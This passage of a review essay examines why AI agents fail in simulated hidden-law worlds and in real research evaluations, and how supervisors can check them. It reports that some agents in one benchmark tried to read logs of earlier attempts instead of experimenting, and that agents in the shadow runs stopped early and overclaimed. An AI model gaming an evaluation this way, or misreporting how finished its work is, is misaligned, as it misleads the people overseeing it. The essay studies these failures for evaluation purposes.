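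The exchange test has the same limitation as the refitting test. Astra chose its structure using its own data, so the test doesn't show that Astra would have found the same structure from a failed agent's data. To find out, someone would have to give Astra those data and let it search from the beginning.

Ji and colleagues ran a similar test with conventional equation-finding programs and neural networks. Given the experiments Astra had chosen, these methods together solved 6 of 64 worlds, whereas Astra solved 39. Given experiments designed by a procedure that knew the true law, they solved 3. Astra's data were clearly good enough to solve 39 worlds, yet the conventional methods couldn't find a law that predicts well in most of them. This is better evidence than the exchange test that inference is hard in Unsatz, because the methods had to search for a structure themselves. It doesn't show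 how another language model would do with Astra's data.

### What the budgets contribute

Few runs had insufficient data, partly because each budget allows 2.5 to 4 times as many experiments as a sufficient set contains. If the budgets allowed only half a sufficient set, the same agents would fail for lack of data much more often.

The budgets may be tighter than they look, because the procedure that set them started from the correct law and never had to rule out an alternative. An agent deciding between tanh and a straight line needs readings at large differences, which an investigator who already knows the law is tanh can do without.

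A larger budget seems to help very little, though, within the range that Ji and colleagues used. In the 40 worlds with the smaller budget multiples, Astra solved 23 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 18. In the 40 with the larger multiples, they solved 25 and 20.

### Recording the hidden variables

Perhaps the agents failed because they could not see the latent states. Ji and colleagues tested this by rerunning four agents on 18 worlds with latent states, with an extra instrument for each one. The laws, budgets, prices and held-out tests stayed the same.

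| Agent | Solved with states hidden | Solved with states recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 5 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| All four | 8 of 72 | 17 of 72 |

The extra instruments helped. Ten runs changed from failure to success and one changed the other way, whereas the two changes should be about equally common if the instruments made no difference. But 55 of the 72 runs still failed with every variable measured. Excluding the networks, the same four agents solved 45 of 60 runs in worlds that change over time and have no latent states. Most of the gap between the two groups of worlds must therefore have a cause other than missing measurements, probably the more complicated equations in the worlds with latent states.

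This is more direct evidence of poor inference than the refitting test, because the agents had to find the structure themselves. It isn't conclusive, because they also chose which experiments to run, and an agent can record every variable but stay within the range where tanh is nearly linear.

In 197 of the 462 final laws that failed, the agent had worked out exactly which variables affect which but had the wrong equations. DeepSeek's law for the twelve-node network was one of these.

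### The opposite diagnosis in DiscoverPhysics

Wiemann and colleagues write that failure in their worlds "is caused primarily by insufficient experimentation". Their main example is the oscillating world, where an agent that measured only the early part of the motion never saw the force change. The refitting test would probably support their explanation in this case. Early readings contain very little information about how fast the force oscillates, so fitting even the true structure to them would give a poor estimate of the period.

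The paper's own count of failures supports the general claim less strongly. For this count, Claude Opus 4.7 summarised each of the 50 runs on the public worlds that missed the accuracy threshold, then read each summary and chose one main cause from a list of seven.

| What the agent failed to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Handle close approaches between particles in its code | 2 | 8 |
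| Design experiments that separate competing laws | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matches its own explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Tell a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on signals from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Keep experimenting when the question was still open | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

Badly designed experiments and stopping experiments too early together account for 11 of Opus's 30 failures and 1 of GPT-5.5's 20, or about a quarter of the total. Poor experiments become the main cause only if they are also blamed for the 15 runs in which the agent never considered the right kind of law. A surprising result might have suggested it in some of those runs, but surprising results don't always have that effect. In a world with ten invisible particles, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times too large for the visible particles to explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

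Eight of GPT-5.5's failures were hardly failures of discovery. In one world, four of its five runs found the correct force law but failed a held-out test in which a particle heads straight through the source. The force becomes infinite at the source, so the predicted path depends on how the code smooths it. In one submission, the predicted path reached x = −252. This can't easily happen in Unsatz, because the benchmark's own simulator runs every law.

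Opus classified its own failures as well as GPT-5.5's, which could bias the counts. They don't seem to favor Opus, which received all the labels for badly written code and for dismissing real effects as noise. But a classifier can give the noise label only if the transcript shows the agent noticing an effect and explaining it away, so an agent that writes down less of its reasoning would seldom receive it, however often it made the mistake. Wiemann and colleagues published the output for every run so that others can check the labels.

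### One label for several mistakes

Assigning one cause to each run is a bigger problem than the choice of classifier, because experiments and inference often fail together and either could be the main cause. In the world with thirty sources, the agents never measured a single source up close. Yet in two runs Opus worked out from its data that the sources differ in strength, then discarded the idea as overfitting. In another run, GPT-5.5 requested four fits in a row that all stopped at about the same large error, and it never tried a different kind of law.

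In another case, Opus calculated that a constant should be 0.159, but its fit returned 0.060. Opus still submitted the law in round five of sixteen. The classifier recorded this as stopping too early, but it could as easily have recorded it as ignoring a contradiction.

The answer also depends on the list of categories. Opus also used a second list to assign each of the 50 runs to a stage of reasoning. That list has no entry for choosing experiments, so Opus could not attribute any failure to that choice. Opus assigned 8 runs to the entry for never considering the right class of law, while the first list has 15 runs under nearly the same description.

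In Unsatz, the evaluator computes what would have happened with a different structure, so nobody has to judge which mistake mattered most. But the refitting test also gives one answer per run, and it attributes the failure of the agent with the straight line to structure alone.

### Uninformative instruments and leaked answers

The Unsatz prompt warns agents that some instruments may be uninformative, but in worlds with such instruments, 115 of the 127 final laws included predictions for at least one of them. These predictions use up some of the 16 coefficients a law is allowed, and sometimes latent states too.

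This can mislead an evaluator who looks only at the form of a law. In the ecology world where DeepSeek's revisions went wrong, its first law had two latent states, matching the number of hidden resources, but both states served only to reproduce the readings of an instrument that showed a delayed copy of one population. Such coincidences may help explain why laws with the correct number of latent states did no better than the rest.

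Useless instruments also inflate the training error. A law that includes a prediction for pure noise will fit badly even if the rest of it is right, so some of the 158 laws that fitted their own data poorly may have been less obviously wrong than they seemed. But nearly all the laws included a useless instrument, so this mistake hardly distinguishes the failures from the successes and can't explain most of the failures by itself.

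An agent may also have information that is missing from the record of its experiments. At ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, Rowstron and Chadha (*An AI Scientist Benchmark*, 2026) built a scaffold called Albert and placed it in five simulated worlds (chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference), each with about five invented rules. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from each other.

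A leak like this would make either diagnosis unreliable. An agent that copied the rules from an old log would seem to have inferred a lot from very few experiments. If it copied a wrong theory, an evaluator might blame its reasoning about the data, even though it had barely looked at the data.

Albert gives each step of the loop to a separate agent, which offers another way to locate failures. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses what to test, and a Technician runs the test. If the Theorist never proposes the right rule, the problem lies in forming hypotheses. If the Theorist proposes it but the Director never tests it, the problem lies in choosing experiments. The separation is imperfect because the Theorist's ideas depend on the results of experiments the Director chose earlier.

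Rowstron and Chadha report scores but don't count failures by role. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Each score is from the best of three runs, with nothing deducted for invented rules, so the scores probably overstate how reliable the agents' inferences are.

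In the second benchmark, Alloy, it can be hard to separate poor experiments from poor inference, even though the task is simple. The agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best material it can, using noisy measurements. Suppose it measures 100 equally good materials once each. The highest reading will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so an agent that trusts it will overestimate that material. One could blame the experiments, because the agent didn't measure the material again, or the inference, because it didn't discount the best of 100 readings.

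Alloy's score also mixes the two, because it combines the quality of the final material with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. When the agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35. A lower score could therefore mean a worse material or just a longer search.

### Where each diagnosis holds

Poor inference is the better explanation when experiments are plentiful and the law could take many forms, as in Unsatz. The refitting test exaggerates the case for poor inference, but the conventional programs' poor results on Astra's data also support it, as do the failures when every variable was recorded.

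When there are only a few possible answers, inference is easier and the experiments matter more. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), an agent with a limited budget has to find which of several candidates directly cause an outcome. Across 3,802 runs by thirteen models, nearly all the failures came from designing experiments badly, leaving candidates untested or collecting too little data to detect an effect. Few came from resolving conflicting evidence wrongly. The most common mistake was to test a candidate without holding the others fixed. If an agent raises the temperature and the pressure together and the yield goes up, the result doesn't show which was responsible. Raising only the temperature would make the conclusion almost automatic. In Unsatz, the same controlled experiment would show that one variable affects another, but the agent would still have to find the equation.

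This result may also be biased, because *Causal Discovery Bench* checks the steps in order, with the handling of conflicting evidence last. An agent that never collects good evidence has little chance to misread it, so the low number of failures at the last step isn't evidence that agents would reason well from better data.

When agents experiment poorly, the reason is rarely that they run too few experiments. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), seven language models probed the genes of organisms in 420 sessions to diagnose what was wrong with them. The models averaged between 7.4 and 24.1 experiments per session, and some probed every gene while others probed about a quarter. The amount of experimenting did not explain which diagnoses were right, and even for the same model, sessions with more experiments did not consistently do better. This result fits either poor experiments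 or poor inference, since the extra experiments may have been unable to identify the cause, or the agents may have misread them.

When agents can run only a few experiments, which ones they choose should matter more. The greenhouse trials are consistent with this. Ding and Feng found that applying other methods to the same evidence did not significantly improve the recommendations, although the agents' poorer starting settings may also be part of the reason.

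The cause of failure also depends on the agent. In the same DiscoverPhysics worlds, by the classifier's count, better experiments might have prevented about a third of Opus's failures and almost none of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 more often needed a new idea, or code that could handle a collision.

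## What the failures show about research judgment

*Research judgment* here means the ability to choose what to test, know when there is enough evidence, and change course when an approach isn't working. It is separate from skill in carrying out the work. An agent can write faultless code for an experiment that can't distinguish between competing hypotheses, or closely fit a curve based on a law it should have given up.

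Scientists also use judgment to pick a question worth asking. Hidden-law worlds barely test this, because the evaluator usually supplies the question. People often supply it in real projects too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists several successes of AI in science and notes that in each one human researchers specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

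### The argument from simulated worlds

In simulated worlds, where an evaluator can see the mistakes, agents are bad at choosing experiments, deciding when to stop and revising their hypotheses. Real research requires the same decisions and is messier. If the two settings are similar enough, agents will make the same mistakes in real research, with no answer key to reveal them. That would be a reason to distrust them there, but the settings differ in several ways.

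Experiments in a simulator usually take seconds. An agent allowed several times as many experiments as it needs can recover from a poor choice, while in a laboratory the same choice might use up a month. Simulators therefore probably make agents look better at choosing experiments than they are. Agents can also do well in real laboratories when they can run many experiments quickly. Scientific American describes an AI-driven system that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and made a protein at a cost about 40% below an earlier benchmark. That project had a number to minimise and enough tests to allow for thousands of poor choices.

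A hidden-law world also has one right answer, whereas a real question may have several useful answers or none. Agents could look worse in simulations as a result, because a wrong law scores nothing even if the agent learned something useful. But in most of these worlds the agent knows there is a law to find. If its search fails, it doesn't face a researcher's hard decision about whether there was nothing to find or the search was too weak.

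Real investigations are also longer. An agent that makes each decision correctly 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of making twenty correct decisions in a row, so a long project depends on noticing and repairing mistakes. Agents can be unreliable even on short tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues calculated that when agents repeatedly tried to identify molecules or ions, with each attempt independent, the chance that all attempts succeeded fell below 5% by the fourth to sixth attempt.

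Researchers have mostly compared agents with each other, so it is unclear how well people would do in the same worlds. Most of Wason's students first announced a wrong rule, and a scientist alone with an Unsatz world might struggle too. But scientists seldom work entirely alone. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that peer review, replication and reputational risk push scientists toward better habits, and an agent faces none of these. The fair comparison is therefore between an unattended agent and a scientist whose colleagues will check the work.

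Finally, models change so fast that a failure measured in spring may be gone by winter. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still judge which ideas and results to pursue. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

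None of those figures measures judgment directly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists research judgment and experiment planning among the remaining weaknesses. A Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at picking promising directions, but that one of them doubts this will last.

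The tests probably make the agents look better than they are, because the experiments are easy to run and the investigations are short. But the tests also used older models, so they understate how well current agents do. Evidence from real projects is a better guide than guessing which effect is larger.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team led from Princeton University, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

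The first question was whether one can break down a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was how to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a kind of prediction model, is becoming less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

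The agents read the literature, repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They didn't get stuck in a loop of errors, though most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents went wrong afterwards. The personality agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it tried one, saw some encouraging results, and settled on it after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches on artificially altered data and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model gives a detector no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion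 "a huge leap".

A calculation shows why it was a leap. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none.

| Chance of detecting a real effect | Belief in the idea before | Belief after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |

A negative result from the weak experiment gives little reason to drop the idea. An agent that tested six sound ideas this way would get negative results for all six about 12% of the time.

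The agents also received plenty of criticism on their drafts from a reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and from outside reviewing tools. Their reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started over with a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

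Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to see whether the original scaffold had caused the failures. A loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, which left little for a strong test of the one it chose. So the experiments were weak in every run, even when the agent used its full budget.

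The study is very small, covering two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have led the detector agent toward its negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so that others can check their interpretation.

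### Choosing the next laboratory experiment

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested newer models on single decisions instead of whole projects. They took 20 decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each one, the agent gets the records that existed at the time and has to commit to a next step. Its score is the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that its answer meets, and the criteria follow from what the laboratory decided.

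GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents met between 18% and 30%. Across all five, answers met 47% of the criteria about what something was, but only 21% of those that required the agent to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound that kills cells also switches on the NF-κB signalling pathway soon after the cells receive it. The signal might cause the deaths or merely accompany them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to tell which, but ranked it second.

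Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one extra sentence for each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. In the NF-κB task, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra then made all five decisions correctly.

| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments on a drug response | 20% | 75% |
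| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Choice of candidate transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Evidence about a DNA motif | 35% | 60% |
| Choice of a sample preparation | 35% | 40% |

Astra ran each hinted task only once, but its success is unlikely to be luck. If it had a 20% chance of getting each decision right without help, it would get all five right about once in 3,000 tries. The hints contained no new biology, so Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it.

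That is probably correct, but the hints also revealed part of the right choice. In the sample preparation task, all five agents chose the condition with the larger peak in fragment size and overlooked a broad shoulder of uncut DNA. Astra's hint was to judge each trace by its whole size distribution. Someone who already knew the answer wrote that hint, so Astra didn't have to work out where to look, which was the hard part. The sentence about causes and bystanders is more promising because it would make sense in almost any investigation. A fair test would be to add it to every prompt and see whether scores rise.

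The 41% figure doesn't estimate how often agents would choose well in ordinary laboratory work, because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that were too easy. An agent that proposed an equally good experiment would lose marks if the laboratory had chosen a different one, and there is no human biologists' score for comparison. Only 61 of the 406 criteria come from tasks about designing experiments, which implies about three tasks. Reilly and colleagues' company, Gamow Labs, also offers to produce such tasks for customers.

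### Which failures carry over

Agents chose experiments poorly in both studies. Both also show something like patching, since adding caveats to a paper whose design is unsound resembles adding a term to a law whose structure is wrong. In the two main shadow runs, agents stopped early.

Other failures carry over less clearly. Neither study shows agents preferring a familiar law to their own data, and the agents did not run only tests that could confirm their ideas. The personality agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and it reported the result even though it contradicted the main claim of its paper. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in their final papers.

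In the shadow runs, agents dropped ideas that the data had hardly tested, whereas in the simulated worlds they often kept laws that the data had rejected. In both cases they misjudged how strongly a result counted, so telling agents to give up hypotheses more readily could worsen the failure seen in the shadow runs.

LabBench and Unsatz seem to show different weaknesses in agents. In Unsatz, most failed agents had run good enough experiments but then chose the wrong structure, while in LabBench agents were better at interpreting evidence than at choosing what to do next. This may be because an Unsatz agent can run a dozen experiments and needs only some of them to be informative, whereas a LabBench agent has to name the best one. Interpretation is also easier in LabBench, where agents have to recognise what a measurement is, than in Unsatz, where they have to find an unknown equation.

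Together these studies cover two research questions and twenty laboratory decisions, enough to show that the simulated failures can happen in real work but too few to show how often. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, based on early evidence from a separate test, InnovationEval.

### Whether a right answer is enough

Researchers disagree about how much a poor process matters if the answer is right. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that an agent that ignores contrary evidence has not produced justified knowledge, even if its answer is right, because nobody can tell whether it will be right next time. Kevin Jablonka, a member of the team, told Science News that you typically can't trust a scientific result without trusting the process behind it.

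An agent that always submits the inverse square law, whatever it measures, will score 100% in worlds with ordinary gravity and zero in the altered ones. If evaluators score only its answers in ordinary worlds, they can't distinguish it from an excellent experimenter. Zhang and Li's agents often gave the same answer after the evidence had been reversed, which shows that this problem arises in practice.

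The opposing view rests on what AI has achieved. In 2026 AI systems proved major open problems in mathematics, and *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions new results from an OpenAI system that came with independently checkable proofs. A computer can check every step of a formal proof. If the check finds no error, it doesn't matter how many bad ideas the system tried first or how poorly it tracked them.

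Faster progress in AI research doesn't show that agents have good research judgment. The evaluation group METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase (reported by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But if agents did half of the work a hundred times faster and people did the other half at the old pace, research would also go about twice as fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses the same principle, Amdahl's law, to argue that the slowest part of research will limit overall progress.

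The two views conflict less when we consider how hard it is to check an answer. Suppose a system is right once in a hundred attempts. With a reliable checker that is easy to run, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one confirmed success. Without a checker, its user can't pick out the right answers from the 99% that are wrong. Easy checking also helps in training, because developers can reward right answers automatically. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy making a similar point, that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to automate.

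In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three also worked on the shadow evaluations, which they cite, so this is not independent support. Bisht and colleagues compare checking proofs with searching for new materials. A proof checker responds within seconds, while calculating whether a compound is stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Trying to make the compound can take months, and the result still needs interpretation.

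Easy verification probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. In most hidden-law worlds, an agent can easily test its law by predicting the result of a new experiment and then running it, but agents often don't. In the shadow evaluations, reviewers pointed out the agents' main mistakes, and the agents didn't use the advice well. A proof checker examines every step without being asked, whereas an experimenter has to use judgment to decide which test to run and what to do about the result.

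For empirical work, the process view seems right in most cases. We have reason to trust a law when it survives tests that could have refuted it, and those tests are part of the process. The agent doesn't have to run them itself. If someone else thoroughly tests a badly reasoned law and it survives, there is good reason to believe it.

### Lasting traits or habits

Bisht and colleagues argue that the failures are inherent in how developers train and deploy language models. Published papers report conclusions and leave out most failed attempts, so models are trained on few examples of scientists abandoning an idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning program trained partly on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Later training toward answers that people prefer may also narrow the range of ideas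 a model produces. Bisht's team asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses and got answers that were similar in meaning.

The failures described as "inherent" could still be fixed. Bisht and colleagues recommend training models in scientific simulations that can check their answers, and giving agents a lasting record of beliefs to revise as results come in. Ríos-García and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, also think developers could reward good reasoning directly.

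Several results suggest that developers can change these habits. Prompts and training both improved how agents chose tests for number rules, and training also improved their choices in the physics worlds. One sentence changed each of Astra's five decisions in LabBench.

Instructions worked less well over six days. After seeing pilot agents settle too early, Kirgis and colleagues told the next two to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a reviewing agent judged that they had explored enough. Both still settled early. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold after the pilot failures. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems.

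Instructions seem to work best when they ask for one specific action, as with the heated plate. They are less reliable when the agent has to remember them for days and decide when they apply. Training could help with that, but the gains so far come from short tasks. The AI reviewers, which kept rejecting the poor drafts in the shadow evaluations, might provide a training signal. But they never saw a good paper from an agent, so nobody knows whether they can recognise one.

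### What to ask an unattended agent to show

Someone who relies on an unattended agent has no answer key. They can ask how it reached its conclusion, but a fluent explanation doesn't show that the conclusion is right. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who spoke to Science News, has found that models can write sound intermediate reasoning and a wrong answer, or flawed reasoning and a correct answer. It is safer to ask for information that can be checked against the log of experiments.

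The agent should list the rival hypotheses it considered, what each predicted, and which result ruled it out. If it dropped a hypothesis after a negative result, it should also state the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. This would have exposed the weak tests in the detector project. Asking another model for more rivals may help, but Bisht and colleagues' results suggest that it will often propose the same ones.

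The agent should name a test that its main claim could have failed and say what result would have counted against the claim. If the agent ran no such test, the supervisor can have the law tested, before accepting it, under conditions far from those the agent used to fit it.

The supervisor should also list the measurements that the agent left out of its analysis, the runs it discarded as faulty, and the readings that its law fits badly. This list should come from the log, because an agent that overlooked a result may also omit it from its own account. An unexplained reading that contradicts the law is a reason to send the agent back to work.

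Last, the agent should explain why it stopped, which rival explanations still fit the data, and what it would do with more time. At their original deadline, the agents in the shadow evaluations reported that their own reviewer still leaned toward rejection, and they listed their next steps. They had spent less than half of their money. A supervisor reading those reports would have known that the question was still open.
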